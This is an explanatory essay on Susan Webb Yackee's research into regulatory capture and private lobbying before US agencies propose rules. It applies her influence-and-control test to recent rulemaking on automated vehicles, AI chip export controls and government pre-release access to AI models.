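# Susan Webb Yackee on regulatory capture and lobbying before rules are proposed, applied to AI rulemaking

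## How US agencies write rules and how Yackee defines capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency that should regulate an industry in the public interest ends up serving that industry instead. Commentators on the left and the right blamed it for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence, because the companies that build AI systems also advise the governments that are writing rules for them. Some of that advice is useful and some is self-serving, and it is hard to say when a government that listens to companies has been captured by them.

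Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, studies how interest groups influence the rules that US agencies write. Her chapter *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) defines capture and gives a test for it. Her article *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) measures the effect of private contacts between lobbyists and officials before an agency publishes a proposed rule.

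### From first draft to final rule

Congress often passes statutes that leave the details to an agency. The agency fills them in by writing rules, which bind the public much as statutes do. Yackee (2019) notes in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, a review of the research, that federal agencies issued 3,410 rules through the ordinary procedure in 2015, about 30 for every law Congress passed that year.

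Work on a rule begins in the pre-proposal stage, when officials gather information and decide what the rule should require. They may start with an Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (ANPRM, or advance notice), which describes a possible rule and asks the public questions about it. Sometimes Congress orders an agency to publish one. Officials told Yackee that they also use advance notices to collect new information, test reactions to ideas and find a form of regulation that the parties can accept. Agencies skip this step for most rules. Between spring 1995 and spring 2006, 647 rules began with an advance notice, while agencies completed 6,146 final rules through the ordinary procedure.

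Before an important draft rule becomes public, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it. OIRA decides which rules are significant enough to need review. Grounds for review include an annual effect on the economy of $100 million and a new legal or policy issue. OIRA may return the draft unchanged or suggest changes, and occasionally the agency withdraws it. Simon Haeder and Yackee found that OIRA suggested changes in about 75% of cases. An executive order in February 2025 extended this review to independent regulatory agencies, which had long been exempt.

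The agency then publishes its proposed rule, formally called a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM). A preamble sets out the agency's legal authority, reasoning and evidence, and the proposed text follows. Publication opens the notice-and-comment stage, when anyone may submit written comments. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires this stage, and courts have also required agencies to consider the comments carefully and respond to them. The agency does not have to change its mind, so Yackee describes the public as having a right to participate in rulemaking but not to influence it.

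Significant rules go back to OIRA for a second review before the agency issues the final rule. This review can still matter a good deal. Haeder and Yackee studied rules that drew lobbying during the review between 2005 and 2011. They found that the content changed by 18% on average between the text an agency sent to OIRA and the text it published.

A rule on vehicle defects shows how US rulemaking ordinarily proceeds. In January 2001 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a 38-page proposal to require vehicle manufacturers to report information about safety problems. The agency received hundreds of comments. Car and motorcycle makers opposed all or part of the proposal, others defended it, and the agency issued a final rule in July 2002. Yackee opens her 2012 article with this case because the usual account begins with the published proposal and leaves out who helped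 shape it.

Agencies can issue some rules without proposing them first. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must give its reasons in the rule. The Act also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function and some other categories, such as grants and contracts, and Congress can write further exemptions into particular statutes. An agency that skips notice and comment often issues an interim final rule, which has legal effect before the public has commented on any proposal. The agency usually invites comments afterwards and may revise the rule in response, but anyone who wanted to influence the first binding version had to reach officials earlier, outside the comment process.

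### Private contacts before and after the proposal

A proposed rule limits what the final rule can contain. Courts are often critical of a final rule that goes beyond the scope of the proposal, because people who would have objected to the new provision had no warning of it and so no chance to comment. Lawyers ask whether the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, and an agency that wants to go much further may have to publish a second proposal and take comments again. A group that gets its preferred provision into the first proposal therefore has an advantage. Its opponents can still argue for removing the provision, but they will find it harder to add something the agency never raised.

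An ex parte contact is a private, off-the-record communication between an agency official and an outside party about the substance of a rule. Court rulings have led many departments to block most such contacts after a rule is proposed. When they do happen, some departments, including the Department of Transportation, require a summary in the docket, the public file on the rule. Yackee, writing in 2011, found no similar restrictions before the proposal. A lobbyist could phone an official or meet one in person while the agency was still drafting the rule, and in most cases the public would not know.

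Officials have good reasons to take these calls. Agencies lack technical data that regulated firms hold. They also lack political information about how strongly various groups will oppose a rule, how best to frame it, and what is likely to go wrong in practice. A conversation supplies both with little effort. Unlike a written comment, it also lets a lobbyist hear an official's doubts and come back with more data. Yackee therefore expected private conversations to be more influential than written comments, and her article found that these conversations sometimes affect what agencies propose.

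Yackee distinguishes two aims a lobbyist may have at this stage. Agenda building means shaping what a proposed rule contains, and agenda blocking means getting a possible rule dropped before it takes effect. Blocking is harder to notice because a rule the agency abandons early may leave little for anyone to comment on.

Legal scholars had worried about this for decades. In a 1975 study of mining law at the Department of the Interior, which Yackee quotes, Peter Strauss warned that early consultation could "cheapen the ostensibly public procedures" if the parties made their compromises in advance. Access to officials is an opportunity to influence them, but it is not in itself capture, and whether influence amounts to capture depends on how capture is defined.

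### Carpenter and Moss: capture as a turn away from the public interest

Yackee's chapter appears in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard University. In their own definition, capture is the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, turns regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward its own interests. This covers statutes as well as agency decisions. It also covers what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get regulation weakened or removed. They think this is now more common than the older kind, in which established firms used regulation to keep competitors out.

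Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should, on this view, do three things:

1. Offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, that is, a stated account of what would serve the public which other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the special interest.
3. Show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring the shift about, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

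The third requirement rules out much of the evidence usually offered for capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president by letter not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter records one interested observer's prediction and is not direct evidence of what the commission then did.

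An industry's gain from a decision also does not prove capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. In a chapter that reexamined the record, Moss and Jonathan Decker found that every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision, though later writers attributed it to the quiet influence of established stations that wanted no new rivals. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero".

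The editors also grade capture by the harm it does. Weak capture reduces a regulation's net benefit but leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation. Strong capture does so much harm that the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced the whole regime. The volume's conclusion defines capture as strong when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below η, where *B* is the regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes a regulation worth having.

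As a hypothetical example, suppose η is zero and a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. Capture that destroys 30 of the benefits is weak, because the regulation still leaves the public 10 better off. If the benefits were 65 and the costs the same, capture that destroyed only 10 would be strong, because the public would be better off without the regulation. The degree of industry influence therefore does not by itself determine whether capture is strong or weak, although Moss and Carpenter expect greater influence to go with strong capture in practice. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare, so they look for remedies short of deregulation.

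### Yackee: capture as control

Yackee defines capture as the control of an agency's policy decisions by a "subpopulation of individuals or organizations" outside the agency. This group could be an industry, a labour union, an environmental movement or a set of state governments. Her view differs less from that of the editors, Carpenter and Moss, than it appears to, because they use "regulated industry" as a convenient shorthand and accept that unions or activists can also capture a regulation.

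The main difference is that Carpenter and Moss put the public interest at the centre of their definition, while Yackee leaves it out of hers. Including it helps explain why capture is bad and gives some guidance on what to do about it, since a weakly captured rule may deserve repair where a strongly captured one deserves repeal. But it also makes capture very hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics as the measure of what the public needs. They say the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines until Congress abolished it, probably comes closest of any American case to meeting all three of their requirements, and even there they call the proof "elusive". They accept that their approach may miss some real cases because they think false diagnoses are the more common error.

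Yackee's definition is easier to apply because a researcher can ask who took part in a rulemaking, what each party wanted and what the agency did, without first deciding what the best rule would have been. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (Yackee 2022) offers some evidence that this matters, at least outside academia. Yackee later asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration. Even when given a common definition, groups that had taken part in the same rulemaking disagreed over whether it was captured, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that it was. Scholars may be more disciplined than lobbyists, but they can also disagree when a definition requires them to judge the public interest.

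Her definition provides no way to tell bad control from good. Philip Wallach makes this point in a review of the volume, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. He objects that Yackee does not explicitly say what public good regulators are supposed to be departing from, and that her data cannot separate "illegitimate business capture" from "business winning arguments legitimately". This seems right as far as it goes. If an industry repeatedly prevails because its engineers are correct, her definition could still count the result as capture. A finding of control is better read as a reason to examine an agency more closely than as proof that it has done wrong.

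### The two-prong test

Yackee's test for capture has two parts, influence and control. Influence is an outside party's effect on what the agency decides. Capture requires influence, since nobody can control an agency without affecting its decisions, but influence alone is not enough. Most disputes about capture address only influence. Someone shows that a company met officials and that a clause changed in the company's favour, and calls this capture. Under Yackee's test, that evidence, if it holds up, establishes influence but not control.

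Control requires more than influence, but how much more is a matter of degree. According to Wallach, Yackee's chapter treats sustained, disproportionate involvement in rulemaking and consistent influence over the results as evidence of control, at least where that influence seems to go against what other political actors want. This is a critic's unfriendly paraphrase, but it fits the logic of her definition, under which control is a pattern across many decisions and cannot be inferred from a single clause. In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler (2020) makes a similar distinction, arguing that businesses may influence federal rulemaking but do not routinely exert "systematic control" over it.

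To see the difference, suppose an agency is drafting a safety rule for electric bicycle batteries. Before the agency proposes the rule, the manufacturers' trade association meets privately with officials. It asks for three years to comply instead of one, and for the rule to leave out independent testing and a public register of battery fires. A firefighters' union wants the testing, and a consumer group wants the register. The final rule gives manufacturers the three years but also includes the testing and the register.

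If the agency would otherwise have allowed one year, the association had influence, and the way it got its extension may deserve criticism. But the association did not control the rule, since its rivals won the other two provisions and the agency could clearly refuse its requests.

Suppose that the agency writes ten battery rules over a decade. The association is the dominant participant in all ten and wins nearly every disputed provision against the union, the consumer group and the state fire marshals. That would be evidence of control and, on Yackee's definition, of capture. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether the public was worse off. If small manufacturers could not have redesigned their batteries within a year, and riders would have turned to cheap unregulated imports in the meantime, the three-year delay might have been the better policy.

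## What two studies of transport rules found

Yackee tested her ideas on US Department of Transportation rules in both the 2012 article and the chapter on capture. In the article she asked whether private conversations before a proposal affect what an agency decides. In the chapter she asked whether any outside group controls the department's decisions, which an answer to the first question does not settle.

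### How Yackee measured the effect of private contacts

The article tests Yackee's argument that private conversations influence officials more than written comments do, because the conversations give officials information they lack. If she is right, people who talk to officials privately should get what they want more often than people who only write to them.

Ex parte contacts are hard to study because they usually leave no public record. Yackee got around this by choosing rules that began with an advance notice, which invites written comments before there is a proposal. She reasoned that people who lobbied privately would also send a written comment, because courts review a rule on the materials in its docket and a group that might sue wants its objections there. The list of commenters should therefore include most of the private lobbying's participants, and a researcher can telephone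 them to ask about ex parte contacts.

Yackee's sample covers 19 rules from seven transport agencies, on subjects such as bridge inspections, school bus safety and hazardous cargo. All began with an advance notice in 1999 or later and ended between 2002 and 2005. The agencies finalised 12 and withdrew the other seven. She randomly selected 230 of the 619 comments on the advance notices, and 133 of those commenters agreed to a telephone interview.

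To measure success, coders compared each advance notice with the document that followed it, either a proposed rule or a notice of withdrawal. They scored the rule +1 if the role of government grew between the two documents, −1 if it shrank and 0 if it stayed the same. They scored each comment on the same scale, according to what the commenter wanted. If the two scores matched, the commenter had obtained the "desired rule shift".

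Suppose an advance notice raises the idea of yearly brake inspections for lorries, and the proposed rule drops the idea. The rule scores −1. A haulage firm that opposed the inspections also scores −1, so it matches the rule. A safety group that wanted inspections twice a year scores +1, so it does not match. In the real data, 91 of the 133 commenters matched, and 68 of those 91 had wanted less regulation.

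### What contact was worth

Of the 126 people who answered the question, 49 (39%) said they had communicated with department officials about the rule outside their written comment. Most of the 49 had met an official face to face. About half thought the contact had a moderate to large effect.

Yackee then used logistic regression to compare people who had made contact with people who had not. Her basic model controlled for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the proposal. The coefficient on contact was 1.219, so contact multiplied the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by *e*^1.219, or about 3.4.

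In the model, a commenter without private contact has a 0.58 chance of getting the desired shift, or odds of about 1.4 (0.58/0.42). Private contact is associated with odds 3.4 times as high, or about 4.7. That is a probability of 0.82 (4.7/5.7), which is 24 percentage points higher. But the estimate's standard error of 0.465 implies a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 8.4 for the multiplier, so the true association could be modest or very large.

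The association held when Yackee accounted for other factors, including appeals to members of Congress, the commenter's age, education and party, and the importance and complexity of the rule. People who had made private contact were also 52% more likely to give officials data or studies, and 62% more likely to give suggested wording. This fits her argument about information, although the survey did not establish whether they shared the material in private.

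Government bodies, mostly state departments of transportation, were the largest source of the contacts, accounting for 39% of the people who made them. Businesses and trade associations accounted for 31%, and everyone else, including public interest groups, academics and unions, for another 31%. Business participants rated their contacts as the least influential, with an average of 1.8 on a scale that ran up to 5, compared with 2.8 for government participants and 2.1 for the rest. Participants were rating their own lobbying, and a company may have reasons to play down its success. Yackee's models do not estimate separately whether contact helped businesses more than it helped others. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that only industry has access to officials.

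On any one rule, everyone who wanted the same direction of change gets the same score, whether or not they spoke to an official. The main result therefore shows that people who made contact were more likely to be on the side that prevailed, but it cannot show that a particular conversation changed a clause. Officials may also have been more willing to talk to people they already agreed with. The measure records the direction of change but not its size, so a lobbyist who removed one minor requirement counts the same as one who removed most of the rule.

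Yackee also acknowledges a problem with her choice of rules, which is that most rules do not begin with an advance notice. Her sample may understate the importance of ex parte contact, because officials who expect written comments may feel less need for private conversations. It could also overstate it, if agencies and Congress use advance notices when they want interest groups to be involved. She suggests modelling the decision to issue an advance notice but did not do so herself.

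### Building an agenda and blocking one

To separate agenda building from agenda blocking, Yackee ran the analysis again on the finalised rules and on the withdrawn ones.

| Rules | Commenters | Coefficient on contact (standard error) | Chance of desired shift without contact | With contact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 19 | 126 | 1.219 (0.465) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 12 finalised | 85 | 0.958 (0.517) | 0.64 | 0.82 |
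| 7 withdrawn | 41 | 2.126 (1.234) | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Contact was associated with a rise in probability of 41 percentage points on withdrawn rules and 18 on finalised ones. (The two pairs of probabilities appear to be swapped in footnotes 31 and 32 of the article, since the coefficients fit the order given here.) The evidence that private lobbying is better at blocking rules than at shaping them is weak. The blocking estimate rests on 41 people and seven rules. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the difference between the two coefficients is smaller than its margin of error. Yackee calls these results suggestive.

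They also do not show that business did the blocking. Of the 20 people who reported contacts on withdrawn rules, only four came from business, while ten came from government and six from neither. The study must also have missed some blocking, because a rule had to reach an advance notice to enter the sample. An idea that officials dropped after an early phone call would not appear in it.

Yackee raises the possibility that agencies make their most important decisions before they publish a proposal, but says her findings do not settle it. The article measures change between the advance notice and the proposal or withdrawal, and does not compare it with what happened during notice and comment. It is therefore good evidence that private contact can matter before a proposal, but it provides no evidence that influence is concentrated at that stage.

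### State officials as a check on business

For the chapter, Yackee compared how much different groups took part in transport rulemaking and how much influence they had at successive stages. According to the index of Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, she drew on a content analysis of rules, a telephone survey of commenters and survey data on state administrators.

Readers of the chapter stress different findings. Wallach says Yackee was confident she had found evidence of capture in the department's rules from 2002 to 2005. Moss and Carpenter, in their conclusion to the volume, emphasize the "highly constructive role" of state and local officials in the comment period. They quote Yackee's suggestion that these officials "may provide a foil to business interests" and so may deter capture.

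Both can be true, because business may have had more influence than any other group while state officials, who have their own expertise and will often have to carry out the rule, kept it from getting everything it wanted. How often they succeeded matters a good deal under Yackee's two-prong test. If state officials regularly won on points that business cared about, "control" is the wrong word for business's influence. If they mostly agreed with business, or lost, the case for capture is stronger.

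She also says only that state officials "may" act as a foil. They can do so only where their interests differ from those of industry, and a state transport department that wants cheaper bridges may well side with the contractors on some rules. The editors are also discussing notice and comment here, whereas the state officials who reported private contacts in the 2012 article were active before that stage. That article does not show that they used those contacts to oppose business.

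Yackee told a senator's staff in the winter of 2011 that no hard data supported the assumption that business dominates rulemaking, according to *Preventing Capture*, an account by the Tobin Project, the non-profit organisation behind the volume.

### Later evidence on business influence

Later research finds that business has more influence at some stages than at others. Simon Haeder and Yackee's 2015 study of White House review found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text of rules. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is stronger evidence of business advantage than anything in the 2012 article, though it concerns a later stage, after an agency has written a draft. It also complicates the case for White House review as a safeguard. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, in their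 chapter of the capture volume, argue that the reviewing office is hard to capture because it deals with every kind of rule. Even if no single industry can control the office, business in general could still influence it more easily than other groups can.

In *Influence by Intimidation*, Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese theorize that a firm lobbies partly to show that it is able and willing to make trouble for the regulator later. Yackee's category of political information already includes the strength of opposition to a rule, and a warning about opposition can easily be a threat. An official who drops a rule after such a warning has learned something true about the politics, but not whether the rule was a good idea.

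Evidence from formal petitions is more reassuring. Anyone may petition a US agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, so petitions are an open way to influence its agenda. Walters (2019) followed all the rulemaking petitions that three agencies received from 2000 to 2016. Business may have taken part more than public interest groups and individuals, but he found little evidence of outright capture and describes the agencies as largely even-handed. They tended to use petitions to revise and soften existing rules, often because technology or circumstances had changed, and he thinks this probably benefits regulated firms most. Firms can benefit in this way without controlling an agency. However, petitions are public, and agencies may be more even-handed when outsiders can watch.

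Officials can also resist pressure. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Rachel Augustine Potter describes agencies that propose complicated rules and set short comment periods when interest groups pressure them. These tactics may protect a rule from an industry campaign, but they also make it harder for a small charity to object. Maraam Dwidar, discussed on the same page, finds that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of organisations with diverse members. A business that wants influence may therefore need allies outside business.

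Scheffler's in-depth study of a single transport rule is the most direct challenge to the idea of business control. After an oil train derailed and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) wrote new rules for trains carrying large quantities of flammable liquid. It published the proposal in August 2014 and the final rule the following May. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Enhanced Tank Car Standards and Operational Controls* (2015) covers tank car design, speed limits, brakes, routes, cargo testing and the notices railways must give. Scheffler found several important limits on what business could achieve in this rulemaking. He also argues that earlier research provides little evidence about the magnitude of business influence, meaning how far businesses get the outcomes they want. Yackee's measure of direction is open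 to that criticism.

One rule can show that business does not always win, but not how often it wins. The tank car rule was also unusually hard for industry to weaken because a disaster had put oil trains in the news. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found in their chapter on US mine safety that regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised accidents. Business may do better on rules that get no news coverage.

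An agency can also change a rule after making it final. PHMSA later withdrew the requirement for electronically controlled brakes. *Putting the Brakes on Crude Oil Train Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the agency said the benefits did not justify the brakes, even under an optimistic forecast of oil traffic. Other protections stayed, including thermal shielding for tank cars and a timetable for refitting older ones. A study that ended in 2015 would count the brake requirement as a defeat for its opponents because it would not cover the withdrawal. But the withdrawal does not prove capture, since the agency may have been right about the costs.

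I think the later work supports Yackee's claim about influence more than any general claim of control. Business has real advantages, particularly in its capacity to take part in rulemaking, but it loses often enough that anyone claiming capture has to show it agency by agency.

### Recording contacts and classifying commenters

Yackee discusses two remedies that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner suggested for private contacts that might affect a proposal. One is to ban ex parte contact before the proposal, and the other is to require a record of each contact in the docket. A record would let opponents answer what a lobbyist had told the agency. It would also help judges, who base their review on the docket and cannot assess conversations missing from it.

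Officials may learn less if they must publish summaries of their conversations with outside groups. A company may not discuss a weakness in its own product if competitors can read the summary, and officials who must write up every phone call may make fewer of them. Yackee does not try to settle this trade-off. She mentions a proposal by Elizabeth Garrett and Adrian Vermeule for government budgeting, which would allow more secrecy early on, when people need room to bargain, and require more openness later. She thinks this approach may also suit rulemaking, because notice and comment gives the public a chance to respond.

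That argument is weakest for agenda blocking, because when an agency drops a rule before proposing it, no later public stage makes up for the private one. An agency could keep a log of contacts while it drafts and publish it with the proposed rule or the notice of withdrawal. This would protect some of the early bargaining and still show who took part. The log would need to record what each visitor asked for, since names and dates show access but not influence. Enforcement would also be difficult. Yackee warns that some contacts made after a proposal may go unrecorded even in departments that require officials to record them.

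She also proposed that agencies sort commenters into types, so researchers could see whether one group dominates across many rules. That would come closer to testing for control than a record of individual contacts would. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island took up the idea. In July 2011, according to the Tobin Project, he introduced the Regulatory Information Reporting Act, which would have created a public website where agencies reported who had commented on each rule and whether those commenters had affected it. Yackee had advised his staff on how to keep the reporting from becoming too burdensome. A companion bill, the Regulatory Capture Prevention Act, would have set up an office to investigate capture inside the Office of Management and Budget, which also houses the White House reviewers that businesses lobby. Neither bill became law.

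The reporting bill would have produced useful data on participation, but its data on influence would have been less reliable. An agency has little reason to report that a trade association rewrote its rule, and officials may honestly disagree about which of forty similar comments persuaded them. The website would have covered only people who commented, so it would have missed a lobbyist who just telephoned. Scheffler objects more broadly that some proposed reforms of rulemaking could increase business influence. A reporting duty could do this if it added work that was manageable for large firms but too much for small groups. Having agencies do the classifying, as Whitehouse proposed, would spare small groups some of that work.

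## US rules for AI: automated cars, chip exports and model testing

Federal agencies have decided some questions about AI after years of public comment and others after none. Examples include automated cars, exports of AI chips and the testing of new AI models. Yackee's studies do not cover these cases, so any conclusion drawn by applying her test to them is an extrapolation from her work.

| Subject | Public comment before the decision | Status in early December 2026 |
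|---|---|---|
| Oversight of automated cars | Advance notice in 2020, proposed rule in 2025 | Proposal withdrawn in June 2026 |
| Exports of AI chips | None on a proposal; interim final rules in January 2025 and November 2026 | 2025 rule unenforced, 2026 rule in effect |
| Government access to AI models before release | None | Framework reportedly complete but unpublished |

### Automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), one of the agencies in Yackee's sample, sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. No standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. A company whose cars meet the existing standards can generally add such a system and put them on the road without NHTSA's approval.

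In December 2020 NHTSA published an advance notice, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), asking whether it should do more. The notice concentrated on four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognising what is there, planning a response and carrying it out. The options ranged from guidance and consumer information to compulsory reporting and new safety standards. NHTSA thought a standard might be premature, because one that measured the wrong thing could give false reassurance or hold back better designs. It later gave the public an extra 60 days to comment, after the law firm Venable asked for more time (*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety; Extension of Comment Period*, 2021).

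NHTSA made a more specific proposal on 15 January 2025. The *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, would be voluntary. Applicants would submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system was acceptably safe for a particular use), which an independent assessor would examine. Participants would report to NHTSA regularly and after certain events, and the agency would publish much of what it received. Joining would also give companies a new way to seek exemptions for vehicles that did not meet existing standards.

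NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. It cited its own re-evaluation, the comments and its progress on other initiatives, which Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) identifies as a new policy framework from April 2025 and a larger exemption programme. The agency has also proposed changes to existing standards that would make it easier to sell cars without manual controls. In March 2026 it proposed to exclude some automated vehicles from a transmission standard, and in June it proposed amendments to the brake standard. Transport Topics reports that the brake proposal would not change the stopping distance requirements. A rule on driving competence was on the Transportation Department's spring 2025 agenda, but according to the law firm Sidley it was still at the pre-rule stage.

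Yackee's coders scored whole rules, but a single provision can show the method. The 2020 notice raised the possibility of compulsory safety reporting, whereas AV STEP would have required reports only from companies that joined. That gives the government a smaller role than compulsory reporting would, so the provision scores −1. A developer that had opposed compulsory reporting would also score −1 and count as having got what it wanted, while a safety group that had asked for compulsory reporting would score +1 and count as having lost.

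However, the 2020 notice listed several options without choosing one. One was voluntary disclosure, and compared with that, AV STEP's conditions look like a larger role for government, so the same provision scores +1. AV STEP also had its own docket and rulemaking number, so a strict coder might not treat it as the successor to the 2020 notice at all. The comparison would also miss the compulsory reporting that NHTSA imposed outside this rulemaking through standing order 2021-01, which required named companies to report certain crashes.

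Comparing the 2025 proposal with its withdrawal is simpler. Dropping the programme scores −1, but the commenters are still hard to score. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, expected AV STEP to help produce an objective standard to which manufacturers could self-certify. If NHTSA did require an independent assessment, the alliance wanted an efficient review based on international standards. One coder might read this as a request for less regulation (−1) and another as a request for different regulation (0). The withdrawal would count as a success for the alliance only on the first reading, although this part of its comment does not ask NHTSA to drop the programme.

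The change of president is the most obvious explanation for the withdrawal. NHTSA published AV STEP five days before President Biden left office. Three months later the new administration announced its own framework, which NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes as designed to prioritise safety, promote innovation and remove regulatory barriers. A government with those priorities might well have dropped AV STEP even if no company had asked it to. The industry had also grown. In 2020 NHTSA knew of one company offering limited rides without a driver in the car. By 2026 Waymo had thousands of robotaxis in 11 cities.

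The Transportation Department's duty to record private contacts begins when it publishes a proposal, so the AV STEP docket should cover contacts from January 2025 onwards but not necessarily those in the four years before. NHTSA was in touch with the industry at the start of those four years, since it had just launched a series of meetings and workshops with carmakers, developers, and state and local governments.

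The withdrawal may make companies more influential later, whatever the reason for it. In the AV STEP proposal, NHTSA wrote that there was little public information even about how many automated vehicles were on the road, and that the companies had filtered much of what there was. The programme would have given the agency data for writing future standards. Without it, officials will depend more on what companies choose to tell them, and Yackee attributes the influence of private conversations to that dependence.

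### Exports of AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. It can skip notice and comment more easily than car safety regulators can, because the Administrative Procedure Act has an exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule as an interim final rule. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for the chips, sorted countries into tiers and made exceptions for small orders. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the deadline for comments. Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from the same day.

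They never had to, because that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, and the Trump administration promised a replacement. The announcement, often called a withdrawal, left some confusion about what the law still required. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, the diffusion rule had moved a November 2023 licence requirement to another part of the regulations, and BIS received questions about whether it still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the chips are going to a third country.

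In January 2026 BIS eased its licence reviews for some chips bound for China. In November it issued another interim final rule, aimed at Chinese companies that use chips remotely. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

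A researcher could not use Yackee's 2012 method on rules like these, because it starts with the people who commented on an advance notice, and an interim final rule need not have one. Her explanation of why private contact works still applies, perhaps more strongly. Officials drafting a chip rule need to know which buyers could turn to foreign suppliers, how many chips a data centre needs and how hard the industry will fight. A company that can reach them during drafting has an advantage over opponents who can only ask BIS to change a decision it has already made.

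For Yackee, agenda blocking happens before a rule takes effect, whereas the diffusion rule already had legal effect when BIS decided not to enforce it. The result was much the same, though, because exporters had not yet had to follow most of the rule. BIS made the decision in the month when the comment period closed, so written comments, as well as private lobbying, could have contributed to it.

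The chipmaker Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). It may have spent more to campaign against the diffusion rule, or because it expected a better hearing from a new government. The total covers all of Nvidia's lobbying and does not show which officials its lobbyists met or what they asked for.

The government had its own reasons for each decision. BIS presented the diffusion rule as a way to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing access for buyers who accepted security conditions. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, mentions concerns about weapons development and cyber capabilities, and the new administration's stated wish to strengthen American leadership in AI. Security and commercial leadership can conflict over chip exports, so a change in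 the weight given to each could explain the reversal.

Chipmakers would have control in Yackee's sense if they usually won disputed decisions. The decisions since January 2025 do not look like that. Two loosened restrictions on sales, but BIS also confirmed the 2023 licence requirement and extended its controls to remote use. Chipmakers may have had considerable influence on the decisions that favoured them, but spending totals cannot establish this.

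### Government access to AI models before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An executive order does not have to go through notice and comment, and this one produced no proposed rule.

The order does not formally compel anyone. According to Just Security, it disclaims mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would permit it, and courts would be expected to quickly stop an attempt to impose it. The government has nevertheless restricted releases by other means. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the AI company Anthropic to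 withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Companies that saw Anthropic forced to withdraw its models for nearly three weeks may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

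The Trump administration reportedly finalised its AI testing framework in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

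Commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* compares the final order with a leaked earlier draft and finds one major difference, a cut in the period for review before release from 90 days to 30. Developers gain from a shorter wait, so their lobbying could explain the cut. But the same commentary says that Trump had refused to sign the 90-day version because it was too regulatory, and it counts the final order as a loss for the officials who wanted the least regulation. Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, also describes visible disagreement within the administration, so the cut could have been a compromise between officials.

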